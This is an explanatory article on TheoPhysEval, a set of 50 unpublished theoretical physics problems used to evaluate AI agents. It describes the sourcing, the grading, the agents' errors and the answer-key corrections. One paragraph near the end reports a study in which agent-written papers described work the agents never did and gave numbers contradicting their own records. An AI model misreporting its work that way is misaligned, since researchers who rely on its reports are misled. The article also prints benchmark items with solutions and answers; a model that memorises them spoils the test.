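# GPT-6 Astra and the 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems (TheoPhysEval)

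## What was tested, by whom, and what was reported

TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 research-level problems in theoretical physics whose answers nobody had published before October 2026. A group of physicists assembled it to test how well AI systems can do the calculations that physics research requires. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues report in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached the right final answer on 49 of the 50. Several of those answers were first marked wrong, until the physicists who had set the problems found errors in their own solutions. The computing charges for all 50 problems came to $116, or about $2.33 each. The group estimates that a world expert without AI could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that a physicist from an adjacent specialty would need considerably longer.

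### Where calculation comes in physics

Theoretical physicists build mathematical models of some part of nature and work out what follows from them. For example, they might derive how a material should conduct electricity if a given model is right, or show that two accepted ideas cannot both hold. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) divides physics research into seven stages: reading the literature and finding a problem, forming a hypothesis and building a model, deriving and computing, simulating or experimenting, interpreting the results, repeating the cycle, and writing up. The 50 problems belong mostly to the third stage, derivation and computation.

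Many physicists would say that the third stage is not the hard one. John Sous of Yale University argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part is usually deciding which calculations matter. He retells an old joke in which a physicist, hired to help a dairy farm, starts by assuming a spherical cow. The point is that physicists look for the simplification that ignores nearly everything about a problem except the one thing that matters.

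Sous gives two real examples. In 1983 Robert Laughlin set out to explain the fractional quantum Hall effect, a strange pattern in how thin sheets of electrons conduct electricity in a strong magnetic field. No computer could directly calculate the behaviour of so many strongly interacting electrons, so Laughlin guessed the form of their wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes all the electrons at once, from the symmetry it had to have and how it had to behave in extreme cases. The guess was right and won him a Nobel Prize. Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher used a different method for phase transitions, such as the point at which a magnet loses its magnetism. They could not solve the problem in three dimensions, so they solved it in 4 − ε dimensions, treating ε as a small number, and then set ε equal to 1.

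Both stories involve a lot of calculation. After Wilson and Fisher had their idea, someone still had to work out the terms of the expansion in ε correctly, and a mistake would have made the result wrong. TheoPhysEval tests that kind of calculation, with the idea already supplied.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reprints one of the 50 problems, which gives a sense of their level. It concerns a one-dimensional system of fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. The solver must write down a Hamiltonian (the expression for the system's energy, which also determines how it changes over time) with two adjustable parameters. At one special setting of those parameters, the system becomes critical, as water does at the end point of its boiling curve. The solver must find the central charge there, which roughly measures how many independent ways the system has to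 fluctuate, and then work out what happens when the system is slightly disturbed. Few physicists outside the specialty could begin to solve the problem, although its wording specifies the system, the method of construction and the quantity to find.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

GPT-6 Astra is a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write computer code. On its own, the model only produces text. To do a long calculation, it needs a harness, software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. The model writes a script, for example to solve an equation numerically. The harness runs the script and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. The model and harness together make an agent. Chandra and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and call the combination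 Astra. In the run that produced the score of 49, Astra could also search the web but received no hints.

TheoPhysEval is a benchmark of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems. The physicist who contributed each problem also supplied a reference answer, and an agent passed if its final answer agreed with it.

Benchmarks are vulnerable to contamination. If the answers have appeared online, the model may have been trained on them or the agent may look them up, and a high score then measures memory or search. Using unpublished problems is the obvious remedy. An agent can still consult the published literature around a problem, which may contain most of the formulas it needs, but a human physicist would use that literature too.

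### From one problem to fifty

The project began in the spring of 2026, when Suvrat Raju, a professor at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem that he had solved but never published. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) dates this to about six months before mid-November, so around May. The model got the answer wrong but came closer than Raju had expected, so he decided to repeat the experiment on a larger scale.

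According to the New York Times reporter Kenneth Chang, Raju was then on sabbatical at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and his partner in the project was Praneeth Netrapalli, who works there (Chang (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, the Russian version of the article). Raju and Netrapalli asked other physicists for unpublished results. According to Kagan-Kans, these were minor but real findings that the physicists had never got around to writing up, and some contributors did a small piece of new research for the project. Raju told Chang that they initially expected most of the problems to be too hard for the models.

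Chang describes the "research-level" problems as harder than a graduate course but well short of the frontier of research. That fits what Kagan-Kans was told about minor findings and the estimate of a day's work for an expert. These are the kind of calculations that fill out a research paper, and few of them would have made anyone well known.

The models improved while the problems were being collected. At a colloquium in September, Raju presented preliminary results in which leading models, which Kagan-Kans does not name, could solve about 60% of the problems. Three of the largest AI companies also released new models that month. Google DeepMind published the documentation for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, OpenAI published the documentation for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The final evaluation included all three, along with two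 Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3, whose parameters anyone can download.

Astra's first score on the finished set was in the high 80s. Raju wrote on X, in a post that Tabarrok quotes, that the score gradually rose to 98% as the experts corrected their reference answers.

Roughly the last ten points of the rise from 60% to 98% within weeks came from repairs to the answer key. Part of the earlier rise may have come from the collection itself, which was unfinished at the time of the colloquium and may also have had errors in its key. Still, some of the rise was probably real, since OpenAI's own figures for its model show gains on other tests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, reports a score of 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of agents on scientific research workflows, compared with 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. On FrontierMath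 Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%.

Chandra and colleagues submitted their paper on 12 October, less than three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. The first round of scoring included that model, so the team had only that time to question the agents' apparent mistakes, send the disputed problems back to their contributors and revise the answer key.

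The tested model was an ordinary commercial product. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of organisations and, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) A physicist could have paid to run the same experiment, which is part of why the result drew so much attention in the field.

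### Who ran the test

The paper has 35 authors, most of them academic physicists, and many of the problems came from that group. The two coordinators, Raju and Netrapalli, are listed last. None of the authors gives OpenAI as an affiliation.

The closest company tie is therefore to Google, through Netrapalli's job and Raju's sabbatical. Google's own agent finished third in the test, behind agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the ranking did not favor the company.

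Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, a co-author, has a smaller tie to OpenAI, which gives him a high-tier ChatGPT subscription free of charge. He told Kagan-Kans that he had written one of the reference answers that turned out to be wrong. Chandra and colleagues disclose in their acknowledgements that they used AI agents, including Astra, to write the evaluation code, analyse the results and help with the manuscript. This is less worrying than it would be in a test where an AI judged the quality of essays, because each problem had a definite answer, and when Astra disputed one, the human expert who had supplied it made the decision.

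### How the news spread

The first reactions came from blogs. Raju published his own account on 14 October, and a day later the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote about the test on Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog. Tabarrok was struck by the corrections to the answer key, because they meant the AI had ended up checking the experts' work.

The longer articles came in November. Kagan-Kans published his on the 17th in the newsletter Understanding AI, after speaking to Raju and half a dozen other theorists. Raju said he had slept badly for a couple of nights after learning the result, out of astonishment, excitement and fear. By the end of the month, a Chinese retelling of the article had appeared on the business news site Huxiu, with a headline that translates as "Mathematics has already fallen to AI. How much longer can physics hold out?" (虎嗅网, *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？*, 2026).

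Chang's article for The New York Times presented the test as one episode in a wider story about physicists and AI. Editors abroad gave it opposing headlines. Brazil's Estadão ran it on 29 November as *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* ("Physicists race against AI to solve mysteries of the Universe"). Two days later InoSMI, a Russian site that translates the foreign press, ran it under a headline announcing a field of knowledge where AI is powerless. Both versions reported the score of 49 out of 50 and physicists' caution that a theory still has to be tested by experiment. The score does not settle the separate dispute over whether skill at calculation will lead to discoveries.

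OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. No paper appears to have reported a score on the 50 problems for GPT-6.2 Astra or any other newer model. Such a score would add little information, because GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem and, now that the set is public, a future model's training data may include it.

Kagan-Kans asked Raju whether there would be a second version of the benchmark. Raju said no: "People gave us the hardest problems they could." Anything harder would be open research, which has no known answers to grade against.

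## How the 50 problems were collected and made checkable

Raju and Netrapalli needed problems hard enough to occupy a specialist, with answers that a computer could mark. Chandra and colleagues list three conditions that contributors had to meet. A problem had to relate to current physics research. Its solution had to be known, simple to verify and difficult to guess. Nobody should be able to look the solution up in the published literature or elsewhere. The organisers also asked contributors not to publish their solutions in the near future.

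Few calculations meet all these conditions. A physicist who finds an interesting result usually wants to publish it, and the conditions ruled out anything a contributor planned to publish soon. A colleague may be able to guess a dull result. Contributors who supplied an existing result gave up a possible publication, as Raju wrote in a blog post that Kagan-Kans quotes.

### Where the problems came from

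Some contributors used unpublished results from their research notes. More often, contributors changed a calculation from one of their own recent papers. In many physics calculations, new parameters give an answer that nobody can guess from the old one, so the result can be unpublished even when the method is not new.

One of the classical physics problems alters a calculation from a 2024 study by three future TheoPhysEval co-authors. They studied small, dense particles drifting in the flow around a pair of vortices that circle each other. The flow speed normally falls off as 1/r, where r is the distance from a vortex, but in the test problem it falls off as 1/rⁿ, with n = 1.5. The solver has to compute the size of the regions from which particles drift into a trap. The contributors could adapt their own code, while anyone else would have to find and understand the paper, then rebuild the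 calculation before altering it.

The group calls these "turn-the-crank" problems because the solver extends an existing result using known techniques. The answers are technically new, and a few might be publishable, but none would change how physicists think about their subject. Supervisors often set such problems for graduate students starting research, because the student has to survey the literature and master the techniques. Established researchers sometimes do similar work in what Chandra's group calls "incremental papers".

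The organisers left out important open problems on purpose. They advised anyone who had solved one to publish it directly.

They wanted problems that were representative of theoretical physics, so they did not discard any just because AI could solve them. Some test designers try their questions on current models and keep only the ones that the models fail. The resulting test stays hard for longer, but its scores are a poor guide to how often a physicist could rely on an agent, because it leaves out the problems that models can solve. Chandra and colleagues point out that they could probably have lowered the scores by writing more problems like the one that no agent solved, but they chose not to.

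The set is only loosely representative of real research. The organisers asked each expert for the hardest problems they could think of, then accepted only those with an answer that was checkable, unpublished and not very important. Plenty of real research fails at least one of those criteria. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in December that the collection took about half a year, which fits the other known dates. It also reported that the problems had to become harder with each new generation of models. The group's own account does not mention this, and it would make the set more adversarial than they describe, so I would not put much weight on it.

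### How the problems divide among fields

The paper sorts the 50 problems into 11 themes. The examples in the table are paraphrases of problems from each one.

| Theme | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Classical physics | 5 | The orbit of two charges under a modified law of electromagnetism |
| Stochastic processes and biological physics | 5 | The best strategy in a game where two hidden players shell three holes |
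| Nonequilibrium statistical mechanics | 3 | How gently one must shake a glass for it to stay frozen |
| Lattice theories | 3 | The energy of electrons hopping on a 16 × 16 grid |
| Quantum phases of matter | 5 | The lowest energy of a magnet with 18 sites |
| Electronic structure theory | 4 | The energy bands of an unpublished crystal structure |
| Quantum field theory | 7 | Whether two theories, drawn as networks, are equivalent |
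| Particle physics | 2 | The rate at which axions turn into photons in a solid |
| Scattering amplitudes | 5 | A new series for π from a formula used in string theory |
| Holography and entanglement | 5 | The Page time of a black string |
| Gravitation and cosmology | 6 | How much a measurement of radiated energy fluctuates |

Of the 50 problems, 23 are in quantum field theory, scattering amplitudes, holography or gravitation, and two are in particle physics. No theme covers nuclear, atomic or plasma physics. Chandra and colleagues say the set is uneven partly because the organisers invited people they knew. They add that some fields suit this kind of test better than others, since quantum field theory is full of long calculations with a definite answer and such problems are harder to construct elsewhere.

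Some of the problems also overlap. Three of the quantum field theory problems have the same wording and differ only in the networks the solver must compare. In the four electronic structure problems, the solver writes a program for single atoms and gradually extends it to a crystal, so an early mistake can make all the later answers wrong. Two problems about photons involve the same particle collision, two about electromagnetism use the same modified law, and three concern the same kind of lattice. By this rough count, 14 problems belong to five families. An agent that is good at one problem in a family will probably be good at the others, so the benchmark has somewhat fewer than 50 independent trials.

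Even so, the problems cover such a wide range that the group does not believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them, and a specialist might struggle with some even within a single theme.

### From formulas to numbers

Many calculations in theoretical physics end in a formula, which is hard to mark automatically because two correct answers can look completely different. The same expression can be written in many ways, and physicists do not all use the same symbols. A language model could translate each answer into standard notation for an algebra program to compare with the reference answer, but the group decided against this because the model could make mistakes. That worry was reasonable, since Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reports that grading errors were among the reasons other physics tests had marked correct answers wrong.

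The group instead gave the agents values for the quantities in each formula and asked for the resulting number. Their main example is a problem about axions, which are hypothetical very light particles. Some theories predict that an axion passing through a solid can scatter off the electrons and turn into a photon. The contributor originally asked only for the rate at which this happens. The answer is a formula that involves the dielectric function, which describes how the material responds to an electric field.

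For the test, the group added a simple dielectric function, in which the material absorbs energy only at one frequency, corresponding to 16.6 electronvolts (eV). They also fixed the strength of the axion's interaction with light, the material's refractive index (1.5) and the axion's speed (a thousandth of the speed of light). The agent had to give the rate for axions of two masses, 25 eV and 15 eV. A 25 eV axion has enough energy to excite the material and produce a photon, but a 15 eV axion does not, so its rate should be zero. An agent that put numbers into a formula without noticing this threshold could get the second rate wrong.

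Other conversions look more artificial. In a problem about the geometry near a black hole's horizon, the solver derives equations containing two labels that can each be −1, 0 or +1, then has to evaluate them with the labels set to 3 and 2. In the vortex problem, the final answer is the sum of three areas, two of which are first multiplied by 100,000 and 1,000,000. The resulting numbers are of no use to physicists in themselves, but an agent is very unlikely to get them right by luck.

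A few answers are easier to guess by luck. The answer to one particle physics problem, for example, is a whole number, the count of independent terms in a certain expression. Guessing does not seem to have made this problem easy, since five of the ten attempts on it failed (five agents each tried it with and without web search).

Marking only the final number means an agent could pass with faulty reasoning. First Proof, a comparable test in mathematics, avoids this by having human experts assess whole proofs, which takes far more of their time. Chandra and colleagues say that in their experience Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but they did not grade the intermediate steps. Under this method, an agent can also fail because of one wrong sign near the end of a long and otherwise correct derivation.

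Numerical marking works only if the prompt fixes every convention that affects the number. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers found two prompts that did not. One, the problem about π, starts from an infinite series for π with an adjustable parameter. The solver has to derive a second series from a dispersion relation, then report how far each series is from π after ten terms. The dispersion relation has several versions, labelled by a whole number N, and the prompt did not specify which one to use. The answer key now accepts the results for N = 1 and N = 2, the two versions that the agents chose. The other prompt, about wormholes in a theory related to string theory, did not specify how to normalise some of the quantities. The group also widened the key for that problem to cover the conventions that the agents had used.

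Widening an answer key after seeing the agents' answers could favour them, but here it barely changes the headline result. Astra passed both problems, and without them its score would be 47 out of 48. For the problem that no agent solved, the answer was an equation that the group could not convert into a number.

### A problem that starts from a paper: the black string

The group deliberately kept the Page time problem to two sentences. The solver must compare two kinds of minimal surface to find the Page time for "a black-string background with two branes at equal angles", π/10 from the vertical, in a four-dimensional spacetime called AdS₄.

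Most of those terms come from holography, the idea that a theory of gravity in certain curved spacetimes is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the spacetime's edge. AdS₄ (four-dimensional anti-de Sitter space) is one of these spacetimes. A black string is a black hole stretched out along an extra dimension, and the branes are sheets on which the spacetime ends. Holography turns the hard problem of calculating the entropy of part of the quantum system into the geometric problem of finding the surface of smallest area that satisfies certain conditions.

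The Page time is when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing. In this problem, the entropy comes from whichever of two kinds of surface has the smaller area. Both start at the defect, where the two branes meet at the edge of the spacetime. One kind runs to a brane, and its area stays constant. The other runs through the black string's horizon to the matching defect on the far side, and its area grows because the region behind the horizon stretches. The growing area is smaller at first, and the Page time comes when it equals the constant one.

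The group expects a solver to start by finding *Information Transfer with a Gravitating Bath*, a 2021 paper by Raju, Karch and others that treats a similar problem in five dimensions. The paper explains what the terse wording means and supplies the equations, which the solver then has to rewrite for four dimensions. Chandra's co-authors call this step straightforward but say it needs some care.

The new equations can't be solved with a formula, so the solver has to write a program. Some terms in the equations become infinite at both ends of the surface, and a program that starts exactly at an end will fail. The usual remedy is to work out an approximate series solution near each end by hand and start the program a short distance away. The solver also knows only some of the conditions at one end of the surface and the rest at the other. A "shooting" routine deals with this by guessing the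 missing starting values, following the solution to the far end, measuring how far it misses the conditions there, and adjusting the guess. Once the surfaces are known, the solver compares their areas and finds the time at which they match.

Raju needed about a day to do this, starting from the calculations for his own paper. Chandra and colleagues estimate that before modern agents, only a few experts knew both the physics and the numerical methods, and that they would have needed several days. An expert working with a leading agent can now do it quickly, perhaps by giving the agent the outline above. In the test, the agents got no outline. Astra and the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 solved the problem, and the other three failed.

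### A problem that starts from an equation: the fluctuating population

The problem on theta-logistic growth is much easier, and it is possible to follow it from start to finish. It concerns a population of microbes whose size X changes according to

dX = X [1 − (X/K)^θ] dt + √σ X dW.

The first term describes growth that slows as X approaches K and turns into decline above it. The exponent θ controls how sharply crowding sets in. The second term describes random changes in the environment, where σ sets their strength and dW is a small random increment. The solver has to compare θ = 1 with θ = 2, choosing K and σ in each case so that the population's long-run mean and variance both equal 1.

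Someone then takes a sample of volume V. If the population is x at that moment, the number of cells in the sample follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events) with mean Vx. The species is detected if the sample contains at least one cell. The task is to find, for each of the two values of θ, the smallest volume at which the species is detected 95% of the time, and to report the ratio V₂/V₁.

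The first step is to find the stationary distribution p(x), which describes how often the population has each size in the long run. In a steady state, the drift of probability due to growth must balance the spreading due to noise at every x:

x [1 − (x/K)^θ] p(x) = ½ d/dx [σx² p(x)].

Writing q(x) for σx² p(x) turns this into q′/q = (2/σ) [1/x − x^(θ−1)/K^θ]. Integrating both sides and then dividing by σx² gives

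p(x) ∝ x^(2/σ − 2) exp[−(2/(σθ)) (x/K)^θ].

With a = 2/σ − 1, the power of x is a − 1. The total probability is finite only if a is positive, so the problem restricts σ to values below 2.

For θ = 1, the result is a gamma distribution, for which the mean squared divided by the variance equals a. The mean and variance must both be 1, so a = 1 and σ = 1. The mean is then K/2, so K = 2. With these values the distribution is exponential, p(x) = e^(−x).

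When the population is x, the chance that a sample contains no cells is e^(−Vx). Averaging this over the exponential distribution gives

∫ e^(−Vx) e^(−x) dx = 1/(1 + V),

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The species must go undetected only 5% of the time, so 1/(1 + V) = 0.05 and V₁ = 19.

For θ = 2, the distribution has the form p(x) = C x^(a−1) e^(−bx²), where b = 1/(σK²) and C is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The average of X² is a/(2b). A mean of 1 and a variance of 1 require this average to be 2, so b = a/4. The requirement that the mean is 1 then becomes

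Γ((a + 1)/2) / Γ(a/2) = √a / 2,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. This equation has to be solved numerically. The solution is a ≈ 0.589, which gives σ ≈ 1.259, K ≈ 2.323 and b ≈ 0.147.

The chance of missing the species is again the average of e^(−Vx). When V is large, only very small values of x contribute, and for those the factor e^(−bx²) is almost exactly 1. The average is therefore very close to C Γ(a) V^(−a), or about 0.565 × V^(−0.589). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives V₂ ≈ 61.3, and the approximation changes the result by less than one part in ten thousand. The ratio is 61.3/19 ≈ 3.23, or 3.2 to one decimal place.

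The two populations have the same mean and variance, but the one with θ = 2 needs a sample more than three times as large. Detection fails mostly when the population is very small. With θ = 2, crowding holds back large populations more strongly, so it takes stronger noise to produce the same variance, and that noise drives the population close to zero more often. The population is below a hundredth of its mean about 4% of the time, compared with 1% for θ = 1. A solver who used only the average population would get a volume of about 3 in both cases, and so a ratio of 1.

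The problem can be solved without any specialist paper, and most of the techniques appear in graduate courses on random processes. All five agents solved it both with and without web search, which was true of only ten of the 50 problems. The problems therefore vary widely in difficulty, and the estimate of a day's work for an expert fits a typical problem better than this one.

### How unpublished the answers were

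The group says that, to its knowledge, none of the answers was publicly available when it ran the tests. For the last electronic structure problem, the contributors took the extra precaution of using a crystal structure that came from a computer search and isn't listed in any public database, so an agent had no published value to find.

The methods, by contrast, were often public. The black-string problem builds on the 2021 paper and the vortex problem on the 2024 one. The fermion problem described earlier builds on a construction that a co-author of TheoPhysEval had published with two colleagues in May 2026. A correct answer to such a problem shows that an agent can understand and adapt the work of others, but not that it could have invented the method.

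One problem uses notation from a 2016 article on black holes, and the group says a human could not attempt it without looking that article up. Astra solved it with its web access cut off. The group concludes that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, including detailed formulas.

Leaks of the answers themselves would be more serious. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems. If a contributor discussed a solution with a commercial chatbot, the company might have kept the conversation and used it in training, depending on its policies and the user's settings. The paper does not give the number of problems involved.

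Contributors' use of AI could also have affected the test without any leak. A problem that an expert solved with a model's help is almost by definition one that models are fairly good at. If the model made a mistake that the expert missed, a similar model might later repeat it and be marked correct. The group's corrections might not catch such an error, because they began with cases where an agent's answer disagreed with the reference answer.

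Leaks probably don't explain much of Astra's score. It still solved 46 problems without web access, so answers found online could account for at most three of its 49 passes. Stronger evidence comes from several problems where Astra at first disagreed with the reference answer and turned out to be right. A model that had memorised leaked answers would have repeated the contributors' mistakes. A leak could still have helped with some of the other problems.

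The answer to one problem, about how much energy passes through the boundary between two quantum systems, has since become public as part of a broader study. It appeared after the group had finished its runs, so it could not have affected the scores. The problem was not decisive anyway, since nine of the ten attempts on it succeeded. The group expects solutions to some of the other problems to appear in the literature before long.

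## The problem no agent solved, and the errors agents made

All five agents failed to solve one problem, both with and without web search. Chandra and colleagues gave them a picture of a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rate of change. For example, f′ = 2f describes something that grows at a rate of twice its current size. This was an inverse problem, because physicists usually start with the equation and work out the curve.

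The equation had to be autonomous, meaning time does not appear in it explicitly. It could have at most five terms and no derivative above first order, and its coefficients had to be round numbers between −1000 and 1000. An agent that concluded there was no such equation had to answer 0.

### The intended answer

The group's solution closely reproduces the curve from t = 0 to t = 5:

f′(t) = D^(1/5) f(t) − 5 D^(1/3) f(t) + 500 f(t − 1) + 550.

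The delay term f(t − 1) makes the rate of change depend on the value of f one unit of time earlier, much as the number of adult animals today depends on how many were born some seasons ago. Solving such an equation requires knowing f throughout an interval before the start, as well as at the start itself. In the group's solution, f is −1.1 from t = −1 until t = 0, when it jumps to about 0.00001.

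D^(1/5) and D^(1/3) are fractional derivatives. One can differentiate a function once or twice, and mathematicians have extended the idea to orders in between. For the function f(t) = t, the derivative of order α is t^(1−α)/Γ(2 − α). At α = 0 this is t itself, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary derivative, which equals 1. The general definition, named after Riemann and Liouville, is

D^α f(t) = [1/Γ(1 − α)] d/dt ∫ (t − s)^(−α) f(s) ds,

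with the integral running from 0 to t. The integral adds up all the values of f since time 0 and gives the recent ones more weight. A fractional derivative therefore has a memory, while an ordinary derivative depends only on how f is changing at that moment.

The shape of the curve follows from the equation. During the first unit of time, f(t − 1) equals −1.1, so the delay term is −550 and cancels the constant, and f stays within about a hundred-thousandth of zero. At t = 1 the delay term almost vanishes, and f starts to rise with a slope of 550. From then on, the delay term is 500 times the value f had one unit of time earlier, so earlier growth speeds up later growth. f reaches roughly 130 at t = 2, 12,000 at t = 3 and tens of millions at t = 5.

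An ordinary first-order autonomous equation allows only one slope for each value of f, but this curve is flat near zero for a full unit of time and then steep while still near zero. A solver who noticed this could infer that the equation must have some kind of memory. But on a linear axis that runs to tens of millions, almost everything before t = 4 would look flat, so the clue would be easy to miss.

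### Whether the question was fair

Few people who read "differential equation" in a problem like this would think of equations with delays or fractional orders. Chandra and colleagues raise this objection themselves and concede that the problem might seem unfair. Kagan-Kans calls it "something of a trick question".

The equation is not strictly autonomous either, because its fractional derivatives are defined from a fixed starting time. If the whole curve started one unit later, it would no longer satisfy the same equation. An agent that took the wording in its usual sense and answered 0 may have been right, but it would still have failed.

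The group replies that researchers often have imprecise data, must infer the process that produced them, and sometimes have to relax their starting assumptions. That is true, but this problem is a weak example. Physicists with strange data usually know what the apparatus measured, which helps them decide which assumption to drop. If a stretched material relaxes slowly, for example, an equation with memory is natural to try. The test provided a curve but no physical system. Other equations with coefficients similar to the group's also fit the curve, and the group would have accepted any equation that gave a good visual match. Solving the problem would therefore have shown skill at fitting curves more than an ability to find the physics behind them.

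### How hard the agents tried

Astra did little work on this problem. With web search available, it used about 82,000 tokens, of which only about 3,000 were output, compared with an average of about 750,000 tokens per problem. The attempt cost 42 cents. Opus, the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5, cost $16.72 on the same problem, and DeepSeek, the agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, used 5 million tokens, but both also failed.

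Astra did better in a private chat outside the evaluation, where it guessed that the equation would need both fractional derivatives and delay terms. But it did not search thoroughly enough to find the right parameters. Computers are good at that kind of search. The solver has to scan only three numbers, the delay and two fractional orders. Once those are chosen, the coefficients enter the equation linearly, so a standard least-squares fit will find them, provided the solver can read the curve accurately enough from the picture.

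So Astra could produce the unusual idea, at least in some settings, but then failed to do the routine part. The chat is weaker evidence than the formal runs because a person chatting with a model can push it further than a single prompt can.

### Giving up on solvable problems

Without web access, Astra failed three problems that it had solved with access. It wrongly rejected two of them as impossible, though Chandra and colleagues do not say which two.

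One of the three asks whether two quantum field theories, drawn as networks of 12 nodes, are equivalent, and if so, how few steps turn one into the other. Astra solved the same task for 13 and 14 nodes without web access, so it had a workable method. On the 12-node version it produced about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 when it had web access and succeeded. On another, about a charge orbiting under a modified law of electromagnetism, it produced 16,000 tokens without web access and 36,000 with it. In both cases Astra seems to have stopped early. The third failure, about fluid flowing over a flat plate, does not fit this pattern, since Astra produced about 7,000 tokens both times.

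Wrongly calling a problem impossible is a serious mistake in a test, but it does less harm in practice than a wrong number. A physicist who knows the problem has a solution can tell the agent to try again.

### Copying from a paper without adapting it

Web search also caused errors. In the problem about particles drifting around two vortices, the prompt specified that the particles start at rest in a frame that rotates with the vortices. Opus found the related 2024 paper and used its starting conditions instead. Without web access, Opus solved the problem.

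Gemini and GLM, the agents built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, made a cruder version of the same error on the black-string problem. They took formulas from the 2021 paper that hold in five dimensions and applied them in four. Chandra and colleagues say some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert.

### Wrong physics, small slips and missing answers

Some agents calculated the wrong thing. Without web access, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek calculated the lengths of shortest paths for the black-string problem, which called for the areas of minimal surfaces. Both with and without web search, GLM asserted that a problem about the frequencies of a field around a black-hole-like object was equivalent to a different problem.

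In both of its attempts at the problem about series for π, Opus misjudged how fast a series converges. Only Astra solved this problem.

Small errors sometimes had large consequences. With web search, GLM made a sign error early in the four linked electronic structure problems, which carried through and made it fail all four. Without web search it passed all four, and this is most of the reason GLM scored higher without the web (26) than with it (21). A physicist who caught the sign error at the start could have prevented all four failures.

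In other cases an agent never gave an answer. Opus repeatedly hit its output limit on a long quantum field theory calculation and had produced no valid answer after 640,000 output tokens. Astra solved the same problem with 36,000. GLM may have had similar trouble, since its output stopped at 512,000 tokens on each of three problems it failed. DeepSeek ran past the eight-hour time limit on one problem.

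Many of these errors might not happen again on a second attempt. The table shows how many problems each agent passed with web search but failed without it, or the reverse.

| Agent | Passed only with web search | Passed only without it | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| GLM | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The nonzero entries in the middle column are cases where an agent did worse with web search. The web caused some of these errors, such as Opus's starting conditions, and others are probably chance, since each agent had only one attempt in each setting. Opus failed only the inverse problem and the π problem in both settings. The group believes that feedback from a human researcher would substantially improve even the weakest agents, which is plausible given how many results changed between settings.

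### What a correct final answer can hide

The group graded only final answers, although many of the prompts required more. In one problem, about a random walk that starts and ends at zero, the agent had to prove its result analytically and then report three numbers. An agent that estimated those numbers by simulation, with no proof, would have received the same mark. Another problem required a one-page derivation. In the first electronic structure problem, the agent had to study how the results change as the numerical grid becomes finer, but was told that this part would not count towards the grade.

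The flat-plate problem shows how much this can matter. The solver has to find the width of the main disturbances that develop in the flow, and the expected method is to simulate the flow in three dimensions and measure them. Astra, Gemini and DeepSeek all got the answer with web search and failed without it. Astra's successful attempt took about 7,000 tokens of output, including any code it wrote. That is very little for a full simulation, so Astra may have relied on published results instead. A working physicist might sensibly do the same, but using published results is a different skill from setting up the simulation, and both get the same grade.

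For most problems this is a smaller worry, because the correct numbers are hard to get by luck. Some of the electronic structure answers had to be accurate to one part in a million, and the agent had to get every value on a long answer sheet right. Most of Astra's correct answers therefore probably came from sound calculations, even if some of the arguments around them had gaps.

Evidence from a different kind of test suggests that such gaps are common. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 longer tasks, graded on the quality of the work as well as its correctness. A manual review of what the agents did found that the best ones were held back mainly by insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, and less by gaps in knowledge or errors in execution. Those tasks required agents to plan the research and write it up, so the finding does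 not carry over directly to TheoPhysEval, but checking only a final number would miss those weaknesses. Written reports can also be unreliable. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found that 114 of 135 papers written by agents failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

A physicist who takes a new problem to an agent has no reference answer and must judge the work directly. An expert who read GLM's black-string calculation would probably notice the five-dimensional formulas. Opus's mistake with the vortices would be much harder to catch, because the starting conditions came from a relevant paper and would look reasonable to anyone who did not check them against the question.

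## Answers first marked wrong and then found right

The physicists who wrote the reference answers made mistakes as hard to spot as Opus's, and the group found them only when it investigated why the agents' answers differed from the reference answers.

### From the high eighties to 98%

In the first scoring, Astra scored in the high eighties (percent), with Opus close behind. Suvrat Raju described what happened next in a post on X that Tabarrok reprints. The group began to investigate the agents' apparent mistakes, and the models, "especially Astra", insisted that they were right and the experts were wrong. The group returned the disputed problems to the experts, who in several cases found small errors deep in their calculations. As the experts revised their answers, Astra's score rose by two percentage points per problem until it reached 49 out of 50.

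Kagan-Kans also reports that the group gave Astra the human solutions and asked it to work out where it had gone wrong, and that Astra instead identified errors in the human solutions. The request assumed that Astra was at fault, and language models often go along with what a user assumes, so this reply is more telling than if the group had asked whether the key might be wrong.

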